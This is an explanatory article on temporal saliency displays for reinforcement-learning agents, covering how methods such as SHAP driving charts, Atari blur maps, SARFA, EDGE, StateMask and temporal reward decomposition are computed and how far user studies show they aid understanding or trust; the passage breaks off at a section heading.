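# Whether temporal saliency displays help people understand or trust reinforcement-learning agents

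## What the displays show and what would count as help

A temporal saliency display is a graphic that shows which inputs or moments mattered to a reinforcement-learning agent over the course of a task. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher. The trained agent is usually a neural network with millions of weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why it acts as it does. Researchers add displays in the hope that a person who watches the agent steer a car or play a video game will see what it responds to and know better when to rely on it.

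Many saliency displays exist, but the evidence that they help users is weak so far. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works that make heat maps of what matters in an agent's visual input, and 13 that explain its actions with SHAP, a method for scoring the importance of each input. A chart of each input's importance over time is one of the most natural displays, but it is almost untested on people. No controlled experiment appears to have given users such a chart and measured what they could then do. Most of the human evidence comes from heat maps laid over game footage or single frames.

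### An agent that drives

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, trained an agent to drive a simulated car down a single-lane road. At each *time step* the agent receives seven numbers, called *features*: the car's speed, its acceleration one step ago, the current speed limit, the next two speed limits and the distances to them, up to 150 metres ahead. The agent then chooses an *action*, a number between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full acceleration). The *policy* is the rule that determines the action from the features. After every action the simulator returns a *reward*, which for this car is made up of penalties for driving slowly, using energy, changing acceleration abruptly and speeding. An *episode* is one complete run down the road.

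The agent does not aim at the best reward for the next step. It aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

γ is a number between 0 and 1. Liessner and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a penalty a hundred steps later still counts about 61 percent as much as an immediate one. The car may therefore slow down now because a lower speed limit is coming up, even though this lowers its immediate reward.

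Explanation is harder here than for a program that labels photographs. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) distinguish explanations of a single action, in terms of what the agent observes at that moment, from explanations of long-term behaviour. They place feature importance in the first group. A temporal display shows hundreds of these single-action explanations in sequence, and it is an open question whether a viewer can work out the agent's plan from them.

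### Three forms of display

*Saliency*, or feature importance, is a number that represents how much an input contributed to the agent's output, as calculated by a stated method. The displays differ in what they assign this number to.

The *feature-by-time chart* gives each feature its own row. In the version by Liessner and colleagues, the horizontal axis is distance along some 800 metres of road. The height of each curve shows the feature's value, and the colour shows its importance. Red means that the feature pushed the action up, towards acceleration, blue that it pushed towards braking, and grey that it hardly mattered. At 270 metres, the car is doing 21.7 metres per second, the limit has just jumped to 33.3, and the agent accelerates fully. The current limit contributes +1.45 to that action and the car's own speed −0.78. The rows for the speed limit after next stay mostly grey, which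 suggests to a reader that the agent makes little use of them. Other charts drop the feature's value and plot the importance itself as a curve. Saulières reproduces one from a machine-control task, with a coloured line for each feature over the episode. Researchers continue to apply SHAP to new tasks. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, use it on an agent that runs an industrial compressed-air system.

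When the input is a picture, it has thousands of pixels, too many to give each a row in a chart, so researchers lay a heat map over the picture instead. One way to make the map is to blur one small patch at a time and record how much the output changes. In a frame from the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man that Saulières reproduces, the agent chooses to move right, and the map marks Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to her right. A *replayed saliency map* shows such maps over a video, frame by frame. Viewers have to catch the bright patch while the game moves on and then remember it, whereas a chart puts the whole episode on one page and lets them look back and forth. A result for one form is therefore weak evidence about the other.

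The *step-importance bar* shows the importance of each time step but not of individual features. Saulières describes EDGE, a method that learns to predict an episode's final reward and, in doing so, identifies the time steps that mattered to that reward. Its display for a lost game of Pong is a row of frames above a strip whose colour ranges from yellow for unimportant steps to red for decisive ones.

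The displays can show less than they seem to. The chart seems to show what the agent was reacting to, the heat map where it was looking, and the bar when the game was lost. But a network has no gaze to record, and a heat map made by blurring measures how sensitive the output is to a patch. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that SHAP-type importance scores computed on a policy explain the agent's decisions, not its performance. So a bright red row for the speed limit in the chart does not mean that the car would drive worse without that information.

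### Three kinds of time

"Temporal" is a slippery word in this literature, because three different things can run along the horizontal axis.

The driving chart shows changes over time steps (or metres) within one episode. Training is over and the policy stays fixed, so the colours change only when the car's situation changes.

The time axis can also cover training. *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Phung and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for building agents that obey safety constraints, and tries it on a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Its heat map has features as rows and 50 episodes of training as columns, though at a glance it looks like a feature-by-time chart. A shift of colour from left to right means that the network has learned something, and the paper reports that the angle of the pole comes to dominate. Because each episode is a single column, the map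 can't show what the agent was responding to when the pole began to fall in the fortieth episode. Confusingly, the paper also promises heat maps "per timestep". It credits its explanations with "better trust and transparency", but reports no test with users. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also looks at change over training, in agents built on language models that play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Its explanations are short statements about behaviour that becomes more or less common as training goes on. Three developers of the environment rated 54 of these for helpfulness.

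The time axis can also cover the future, as the agent predicts it from one moment. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a figure of the rewards that an agent expects in each of the next 40 time steps (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to help explain agents, likewise spreads the return that an agent expects from an action over the steps in which the rewards should arrive, and treats this as a separate kind of explanation from feature importance. For the car, such a figure drawn at the 270-metre mark would show the penalties that the agent expects further down the road. The heights would be amounts of reward rather than importance, so if users do well with this kind of forecast, the result supports forecasts but is very weak evidence about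 importance charts.

### What would count as help

People want three things from these displays. The first is *understanding*, or gaining a better *mental model*, a working idea of how the agent decides. The second is *calibrated trust*, which is high when the agent is right and low when it is wrong. The third is *debugging*, or finding out that an agent has a fault and what the fault is. A viewer can achieve one of these without another. For example, someone might predict everything a self-driving car does and still not notice that it ignores one of its sensors.

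Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, collect ways of measuring help by what people can do. The simplest is next-action prediction, in which participants see a situation and an explanation and predict the agent's next action. Scoring is easy because the experimenter only has to run the policy, but common sense may be enough to answer correctly. Almost anyone would guess, even without a chart, that a car slows down before a lower speed limit. The explanation also must not reveal the answer, so the chart by Liessner and colleagues, which shows the action in its own row, would need that row covered. An agent may also take thousands of actions in an episode, and predicting one correctly does not prove that a person understands the purpose of the whole sequence.

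*Goal identification* is at the other end of the scale. Experimenters train several agents in the same environment on different rewards, then ask participants to choose a given agent's goal from a list. Towers and colleagues did this in Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, and lose a life as fast as possible. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. They argue that because a reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward over an episode, a user who cannot identify its goal has missed the most important thing about it. The test requires a separate reward function and a separately trained agent for every goal on the list.

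This test is only partly fair to a saliency map, which explains the agent's next action, not its goals. A low score might mean only that the map never contained the information being tested. But a developer looking for a fault wants to know the agent's goal, and a map that leads people to the wrong goal misleads them, whatever its inventor intended. Gyevnar and Towers point out that researchers can run the two tests side by side, which seems the right way to settle the question for any particular display.

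Sub-goal prediction, which means saying what the agent is trying to do over the next handful of steps, falls between the two. This is often what people most want to know, but there is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers have to label the situations by hand. A different kind of test is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act otherwise. For example, would the car still brake if the lower limit were 50 metres further off? Gyevnar and Towers illustrate this test with an explanation that picks out the most important elements of a scene, and the test looks like the closest match to what an importance display offers.

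Other tests resemble decisions that people face in practice. Towers and colleagues describe a study by Septon and colleagues, who trained agents on a ranked list of reward functions, from the best human behaviour down to the irrational, and asked participants which of two agents was better. Asking people to find a fault is an even more direct test. Liessner and colleagues remark that if high speed pushed their car to accelerate further, this would be a strong sign of misbehaviour. One could train a car with that defect, show the chart to some people and the same curves without colour to others, and count how many in each group notice. Their paper prints both versions, but they did not run the comparison, and they concluded that the method is helpful from their own reading of a test drive.

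Trust is hard to measure because more of it is not always better. An average rating of four out of five is good if the agent is sound and bad if it is broken. Milani and colleagues warn about explanations that are plausible but do not reflect the agent's actual decision process. Such explanations may raise trust without justifying it. (The degree to which a display reflects what drives the agent is its *faithfulness*, which can be tested without human participants.) To see whether trust is calibrated, an experimenter needs people's confidence in each answer and a record of which answers were correct. A single rating at the end is not enough. In the user study for *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people worked out the next action in Ms. Pac-Man situations, and the experimenters recorded accuracy, response time and, after all four trials, one overall rating of trust on a five-point scale. Despite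 the method's name, the participants worked from a decision tree, a flowchart of if-then rules, so the study did not test a SHAP chart.

The most common measure, and the easiest to collect, is self-report, in which users rate how well they understood an explanation, how easy it was and how confident they are. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings capture users' opinions of an explanation and cannot show whether it works for a given purpose. Ratings may also shift with the wording of the question and with who answers. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability", an explanation's power to change what people do. They would still keep the ratings, because people are unlikely to adopt a tool they dislike and because researchers need both kinds of data to check whether the users who feel sure are right. Users who are confidently wrong may end up worse off than if they had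 seen no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, so that researchers don't credit a display with a score that guesswork or common sense would have produced. They suggest timing the answers as a rough and noisy gauge of mental effort. Their paper is a proposal illustrated with an invented grid world of soldiers and skeletons, and it includes no experiment.

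Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning report no user study. In a later version of their survey, cited by Towers and colleagues, Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers (22 percent). Saulières counts 55 of 238 (23 percent), but gives the identical figure for works that compare their method with a rival one, so it may be wise not to rely on it too heavily. Both counts include any study with users, even those that only collected ratings. Studies that test users with questions that have a right answer are rarer. Towers and colleagues speak of "only a few", though the number is growing.

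## How the displays are computed

A red stretch of curve on a driving chart and a bright patch on a game frame both mark something as important, but they come from different calculations and mean different things. Most of the methods change a feature, a patch of pixels or an action, run the network again, and measure how the output changes. They also differ in which output they measure.

### Shapley values and SHAP

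The scores in the driving chart are based on a method from game theory, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, for dividing money that several players earn together according to what each contributed. Each player receives the average amount by which the total rises when they join, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. When the method is used to explain an agent, the features are the players, and the amount to be divided is the difference between the action the agent takes in its actual state and the action it would take if it knew nothing about the state.

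For a policy with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the action the agent takes given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in action from adding feature i.

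Suppose a simplified car observes only its speed and the speed limit. Given neither, it would choose an action of 0.1. Given only its speed, which is high, it would choose −0.3. Given only the limit, which is also high, it would choose 1.0, and given both, it chooses 0.8. When the speed is added first, it contributes −0.4 and the limit then contributes 1.1. When the limit is added first, it contributes 0.9 and the speed then contributes −0.2. Averaged over the two orders, the speed contributes −0.3 and the limit contributes 1.0, which add up to the 0.7 difference between 0.1 and 0.8.

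A neural network with seven inputs cannot run on three, so "knowing only S" needs a definition. SHAP usually defines it using *background data*, a collection of other states. It keeps the features in S at their present values, copies the others from a background state, and runs the policy. It repeats this for every background state, and v(S) is the average of the resulting actions. When S is empty, v(S) is the agent's average action over the background data, which Liessner and colleagues call the *base rate*.

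Every score is therefore a comparison with the background. A speed of 21.7 metres per second is fast compared with town driving but slow compared with motorway driving, so the sign of its score may change with the background. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, shows that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only one has a certain set of desirable properties, but this result does not determine which background to use.

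The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. Seven features can be revealed in 5,040 orders, which involve 128 different sets of known features, and each set requires running the network once for every background state. This is feasible for the car but not for a picture with thousands of pixels, so SHAP software usually approximates the result.

### From a test drive to a chart

Liessner and colleagues build their chart, which they call an RL-SHAP diagram, in four steps. They first train the driving agent with an *actor-critic* method, which trains two networks together. The actor turns the seven features into an action, and the critic estimates the return that will follow. The explanation requires no changes to training. After training, they explain only the actor.

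Next they send the agent down a new, randomly generated route and record the state and the action at every time step. They could have fed it random inputs instead, but these might include combinations that the agent never met in training, where its output means little. (Filling in absent features from other states can create such combinations too.)

They then compute SHAP values for each recorded state, with the recorded states as the background data. They use an approximation based on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for the actual state with its output for a background state and traces the difference back through the layers to the inputs.

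The last step is to draw nine stacked panels, all plotted against distance. The top two show the car's speed with the speed limit, and the agent's action with a grey line at the base rate. The other seven show the features, coloured by SHAP value. The colour scale runs from −1 to +1, the agent's range of actions, so a contribution above +1 presumably looks no redder than one of +1.

At 270 metres, where the limit has just risen and the car accelerates fully, the numbers add up like this:

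| Part of the explanation | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Speed (21.7 m/s) | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Previous acceleration (2.1 m/s²) | +0.09 | −0.61 |
| Current speed limit (33.3 m/s) | +1.45 | 0.84 |
| Next two speed limits and the distances to them | +0.16 | 1.00 |

The last four features must together contribute +0.16 to reach the total of 1.0. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent is accelerating fully mainly because the speed limit is high. The car's speed scores −0.78, which counts towards braking, even though the car is well below the limit. The score is relative to the other states of the test drive, and 21.7 metres per second is presumably fast for that drive. The room left under the new limit is reflected in the limit's own score.

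They then interpret the whole route. Over the first 70 metres, the speed row is red because the car's low speed pushes it to accelerate. The row then fades to grey and turns blue at high speeds, so they infer that the agent tries to keep to a particular average speed. The row for the current limit has some of the strongest colours. Around 300 metres, the row for the distance to the next limit turns blue because a lower limit is coming up, and they attribute most of the drop in the action to this feature. The previous acceleration acts like inertia. If the car was accelerating, that pushes it to keep accelerating, which fits the reward's penalty for abrupt changes.

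These interpretations are plausible, but the mostly grey rows for the speed limit after next are weak evidence that the agent makes little use of it. On this route, the car never had two changes of limit within 150 metres ahead of it, so the distance to the second one stayed at its maximum of 150 metres. A feature that never varies in the background data has a SHAP value of zero however much the agent relies on it, because copying its value from another state changes nothing. The distance row would therefore have been grey for any agent. A route with limits closer together would have been a fairer test.

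### Blurring parts of a frame

For agents that play from the screen, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, score the picture patch by patch. Their agents receive each frame as a grid of 80 by 80 grey pixels. To score one spot, they make an altered frame:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask with high values at the chosen spot that fall towards 0 further away. The altered frame is therefore blurred around the spot and sharp everywhere else. They run the network on both frames and calculate two scores:

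policy saliency = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

value saliency = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

π(I) is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the possible actions, before it converts them into probabilities. The double bars and the square mean that one squares the change in each action's score and adds up the results. V(I) is the network's estimate of the return. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 altered versions of each frame. They then enlarge the scores to the size of the screen and tint the video with them, blue for the policy and red for the value.

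The method uses blur because it removes information without adding much. A grey square would hide the ball in Pong just as well, but it would also add edges that might affect the network's output. Blurring only makes the ball's position less certain. An older approach uses *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes in response to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradients are quick to compute, but these tiny changes often don't correspond to anything that could happen in the game, and the resulting maps are hard to interpret.

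A video of the maps can show changes that a single frame cannot. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. In one game, the value saliency was weak at first, but 20 frames later it appeared on the bricks at the far left and stayed there for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game, and they interpret the change as a switch into a "tunneling mode".

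Squaring removes the sign, so the blur map shows only that a patch made a difference, whereas the driving chart shows whether a feature pushed the action up or down. The policy score can be high even when the agent's behaviour would not change. If blurring a patch raises the raw scores of all actions equally, the action probabilities stay the same, but the patch is still highlighted.

The method also blurs only the current frame, although these agents have a memory that carries information over from earlier ones. In Pong, the maps showed almost no saliency on the ball as it approached the agent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move predictably, so the agent hardly needs to check them in each frame. This explanation doesn't establish whether the agent had stored the ball's path or was following a fixed routine. Either way, low saliency on an object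 doesn't mean that the object is irrelevant to the agent's plan.

### Isolating the chosen action

A blur map of the policy counts changes in the score of every action, including those the agent was never going to take. Puri, Verma and colleagues developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move* (2019) to isolate the action the agent did take. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen.

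In chess, one can perturb the input by removing a piece. Suppose the display is meant to explain a bishop move to b6 that is part of a trap. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it changes White's prospects for every move. Removing a black pawn on c6 doesn't change the value of the move to b6, but it makes moving the bishop to b4 more attractive, so a method that adds up changes over all actions marks the pawn too.

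SARFA works with *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. The method first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action â is

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a))

with the sum running over all actions that are legal both before and after the change. If s′ is the state without the feature, then Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â) is the share that the chosen action loses. Puri and colleagues call this *specificity*. Removing the queen lowers all the Q-values by roughly the same amount, so the shares hardly move and Δp is close to zero.

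For the other part, *relevance*, they leave out the chosen action and compute shares among the remaining ones, with and without the feature. They compare the two sets of shares by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical. They turn it into a score between 0 and 1, K = 1 / (1 + D). Removing the pawn shifts the shares among the other moves, so D is high and K is low. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

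S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This kind of average is low whenever either part is low. If removing a piece lowers the chosen move's share by 50 percentage points (Δp = 0.5) and barely affects the other moves (D = 0.25, so K = 0.8), the piece's saliency is 0.62. If the removal also strongly affects the other moves (D = 4, so K = 0.2), the saliency drops to 0.29. If Δp is only 0.02, the saliency is about 0.04 even with K at 0.8.

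To justify the formula, Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 chess puzzles. The harmonic mean matched these marks better than an ordinary average, a geometric mean or the smaller of the two parts. This tests agreement with experts, who may see good reasons for a move that played no part in the program's choice. The scale also runs only from 0 to 1, so it can't represent the negative Δp of a piece that made the move less attractive.

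Puri and colleagues also draw SARFA maps for frames of Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, and these look more focused than the blur maps. But each map explains only one action, and a video of the maps would not show which of those actions decided the game.

### Which steps decided the result

A step-importance bar has to connect each time step to the result of the whole episode. The critic estimates the return at each step to help train the policy. These estimates tend to be similar over a run of successive states, so it is hard to single out important steps by picking the ones with the highest estimates.

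Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, use recorded episodes and need no access to the agent's network. Each record contains the state and action at every step and the final reward, such as a win or a loss. They train a second model to predict the final reward from the rest of the record. In this model, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, first summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs to similar inputs, then turns each summary into a number. It takes account of similarities between steps and also between whole episodes. Finally, a linear regression adds up the numbers:

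predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

f₁ is the number for the first step, w₁ is its weight, and T is the length of the episode. The weights provide the importance of the steps. Guo and colleagues put this simple, readable part at the end of the model on purpose. Other models assign weights to the steps at the input, and research had shown that such weights can fail to reflect what the rest of the model does with them.

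By default, EDGE uses one set of weights for all episodes, so it gives the fiftieth step the same importance in every game. This is reasonable only if the games unfold in similar ways. Guo and colleagues note that games by the same agent usually start from similar states and follow the same policy, but the assumption is less likely to hold for a long game with many branches. To adapt the explanation to a particular game, they suggest either adding steps that correlate strongly with the important ones or using a small network to produce new weights for each episode.

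The more serious problem is that a weight reflects how much a step helps to predict the result, not whether the step caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marks the last few steps, in which the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues say that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake probably came earlier, and someone trying to repair the agent would have to look at those earlier steps.

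Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervene in the game instead. They leave the agent as it is and train a second network, the *mask*, to interfere with it. At each step the mask receives the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual. If it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's own. The aim is to find the steps at which random actions leave the return unchanged:

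minimise | η(masked agent) − η(original agent) |

η is the expected return. A mask that never interferes would solve this perfectly and be useless, so Cheng and colleagues also require it to replace at least a set share of the actions. After training, the importance of a step is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action alone. The masks came fairly close to the aim: across ten games, the masked agents' return differed from the original by about 5 percent on average and 15 percent at most.

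In Pong, the agent can safely move at random for a few steps after hitting the ball, because the ball is flying away. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, a random move may lose the point. Once the ball is out of reach, random moves again make no difference. StateMask should therefore treat the final moments of a lost point as unimportant, although they predict the loss perfectly. This definition of importance is more useful to someone looking for a mistake than one based on predicting the outcome.

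The absolute value in the objective matters most when the agent is bad. If the agent makes a move so bad that a random one would be better on average, replacing that move would raise the return and widen the gap. The mask therefore keeps the move, and the step counts as important. If the mask simply maximised the return, it would replace the move, and the agent's mistake would count as unimportant.

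A later paper from the same group, *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), does make this change. It assumes that a random action is never better on average than following the agent's policy. The masked agent then cannot outperform the original, so closing the gap amounts to maximising the masked agent's return. A small bonus each time the mask replaces the agent's action with a random one keeps the mask from doing nothing. Training becomes simpler and faster. The assumption is reasonable for a competent agent, but it can fail at the steps where a faulty agent goes wrong. The StateMask paper had tried plain maximisation and found that it gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents.

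Cheng and colleagues acknowledge other limits of StateMask. It needs a simulator, because random actions would be dangerous in a real car in traffic. If one step helps the result and another harms it, the effects of random actions at both may cancel out, and the mask may miss both steps. Cheng and colleagues also concede that showing people the critical states may not be the best way to present the explanation, and they hope to turn the states into descriptions of strategy.

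### Maps for near and distant rewards

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split up the agent's forecast of its return. An ordinary Q-value is a single number. Their network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action, namely the discounted reward that the agent expects at each of N successive steps and the sum of everything after that:

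Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + E[γR₁] + … + E[γᴺ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁] + E[all later rewards]

Here E stands for the expected value, R₀ is the reward for the present step (the last subscript is N − 1), and the final term is also discounted. This is called *temporal reward decomposition*. In the paper's small example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth four points, or down past four coins worth one point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The decomposition shows the difference, with 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down.

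Because each future reward has a separate output, each can have its own heat map. Towers and colleagues set N to 40 and use GradCAM, a gradient method that calculates how strongly a chosen output depends on the features a network layer has detected in different parts of the picture. In a frame of Breakout, the map for the reward one step ahead centres on the ball. In the map for the reward 40 steps ahead, the bricks matter more than the ball. This makes sense because the ball will have moved by then, while the remaining bricks determine what the agent can still hit. A map based on the ordinary Q-value would have mixed these two patterns.

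These maps explain a forecast of reward, so they show only indirectly why the agent chose an action. They also require retraining, because an ordinary network has no separate outputs for future rewards. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals (399 against 387 in one comparison on Breakout with N = 25). Even with similar scores, the two networks may rely on different parts of the picture, so the maps are evidence only about the retrained agent.

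Someone who moves between these displays also has to relearn the colours. In the driving chart, red and blue show the two directions in which a feature can push the action. In the Atari videos by Greydanus and colleagues, blue shows saliency for the policy and red shows saliency for the value. In the GradCAM maps, red means important and blue means unimportant.

Saulières sorts explanations by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. EDGE and StateMask relate the steps of a sequence to its result, while the driving chart and the SARFA maps explain one action at a time.

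| Method | Input | Output it explains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-SHAP chart, Liessner and colleagues | Seven features at each step of a test drive, with the whole drive as background | The action | How far did each feature push this action above or below the average one? |
| Blur map of the policy, Greydanus and colleagues | The current frame, with one patch blurred at a time | The raw scores of all actions | Where would blurring the picture change the action scores? |
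| Blur map of the value, Greydanus and colleagues | The same | The estimated return | Where would blurring change how well the agent expects to do? |
| SARFA, Puri and colleagues | A position or frame, with one feature altered at a time | The Q-value of the chosen action relative to the others | Which features favour this action in particular? |
| EDGE, Guo and colleagues | Recorded states, actions and final rewards | The final reward, as a second model predicts it | Which steps help to predict the result? |
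| StateMask, Cheng and colleagues | The state at each step, with some actions replaced by random ones | The expected return | At which steps does the agent's own action make a difference to the return? |
| Temporal reward decomposition with GradCAM, Towers and colleagues | The current picture, given to a retrained agent | The reward expected a chosen number of steps ahead | Which parts of the picture matter to a near or a distant reward? |

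## What theory says an importance curve can mean

When a feature's importance curve rises halfway through an episode, it can mean that the feature had more influence on the agent's action, that it had more influence on the result, or only that it made the result easier to predict. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats these as three separate things to explain and defines a Shapley value for each.

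### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*Behaviour* is the agent's choice of action in a given state. *Outcomes* are the consequences of that choice, and Beechey and colleagues focus on one, the expected return. *Predictions* are estimates of the outcome, made by the agent or by an observer.

The Shapley formula is the same for all three. Only v(S) changes, the value when the features in S are known and the others are not, which game theorists call the *characteristic function*. For a state s, the three versions are:

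behaviour: v(S) = average of π(a | s′) over all states s′ that match s on the features in S

outcome: v(S) = expected return from s if the agent knows only the features in S whenever it is in s, and knows everything elsewhere

prediction: v(S) = average of V(s′) over all states s′ that match s on the features in S

Here π(a | s′) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s′, and V(s′) is the estimated return from s′. The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. In the outcome version, an agent that lacks some features chooses its actions with the probabilities in the behaviour average. If the policy turns right in 70 percent of the matching states, this agent turns right with probability 0.7.

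Outcomes and predictions are easy to confuse because both are measured as return. When explaining outcomes, hiding a feature can make the agent choose a worse action and lose reward, whereas when explaining predictions, the agent acts as usual and only the prediction gets worse.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with noughts and crosses. Their agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the expected return is always zero. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent from completing a line. All nine squares get a prediction score of zero, because nobody needs to see the board to forecast a draw. The opponent's two marks get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. A blank map of the value estimate would be correct, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the agent had to notice.

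A feature can also matter to the forecast of return but not to the choice of action. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pests in a field that an agent irrigates. Pests reduce the harvest, and so the expected return, but they don't change how much water the agent should use. In a numerical version, the agent chooses a between −1 and 1 and receives a reward of 100 × S₂ + a × S₁. The best action depends only on whether S₁ is positive or negative, yet a small change in S₂ moves the return 100 times as much as the same change in S₁.

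The three kinds of score can differ in sign for the same feature at the same moment. Beechey and colleagues compute all three over one episode of a small version of Mastermind. The agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code of As and Bs, and loses a point for each wrong guess. The hidden code is AB, and the agent first guesses AA. Before that guess, no feature of the empty board gets an outcome score, because any first guess would be equally good, but the empty row where the guess will go gets large behaviour scores. The agent then learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets large positive behaviour and outcome scores because it narrows down the possible codes. Its prediction score is strongly negative because two codes are still possible, whereas learning that neither letter was right would have left only one.

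Beechey and colleagues classify the driving chart by Liessner and colleagues as an explanation of behaviour. Other researchers run SHAP on the value function and so explain predictions. None of the earlier Shapley methods that Beechey and colleagues review explains outcomes. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out that every combination of a state and a set of known features requires a separate estimate of expected return, which means 128 estimates per state with seven features. They propose training neural networks to approximate the results.

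### A sign with two readings

In the main example by Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving vehicle passes two junctions, each with a sign giving the direction and distance to its destination. The vehicle loses one point for each action and earns ten for arriving. At the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the vehicle turns right, though a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route. At the second, the sign reads "left, 2 miles" and the vehicle turns left and arrives. A wrong turn there would have taken it off the map and ended the episode.

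The vehicle turns right at the first junction. If neither reading is known, the vehicle is equally likely to be at either junction, so the probability of a right turn is 0.5. Knowing either that the direction is right or that the distance is 10 miles identifies the first junction and raises the probability to 1. Whichever reading comes first therefore adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each reading's average contribution over the two orders is 0.25.

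| Junction and target | Neither known | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Score of each reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First: outcome | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First: prediction | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second: outcome | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Second: prediction | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +0.25 |

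Beechey and colleagues describe the vehicle as following the direction and not using the distance. The distance still gets half the credit in the behaviour scores because, on this route, it identifies the correct action just as well. A reader who sees the equal scores would probably conclude that the vehicle uses both, but it might drive the same way if the distances on both signs were painted over.

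They make the same point with two imaginary agents. Agent A steers by the direction reading and turns at random if that reading is hidden. Agent B can steer by either direction or distance. When both readings are visible, the two agents drive identically. But agent A's scores are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, while agent B's are 0.25 for each. The scores therefore depend on what the agent would do if a reading were missing, which nobody can observe on a normal drive. Averaging over matching states, as in the formulas above, gives agent B's scores whichever agent is driving.

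SHAP software usually copies missing features from background states instead, which can combine readings that don't belong together. When only the distance of 10 miles is known, half of the filled-in signs read "right, 10 miles" and half read "left, 10 miles". A vehicle that follows only the direction turns left at the second kind, so the probability of a right turn stays at 0.5 and the distance correctly gets no credit, since the vehicle doesn't use it.

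But using mixed states requires running the network on a sign it has never encountered, where its output may be arbitrary. Beechey and colleagues prefer matching states for this reason, though they accept that the choice may depend on the user. Mixed states are probably better for an engineer who wants to know whether the car relies on a particular sensor, and matching states for someone who wants to know what information the action reflects. Either way, the reader has to know which method produced the curve.

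### Jumps in the curve

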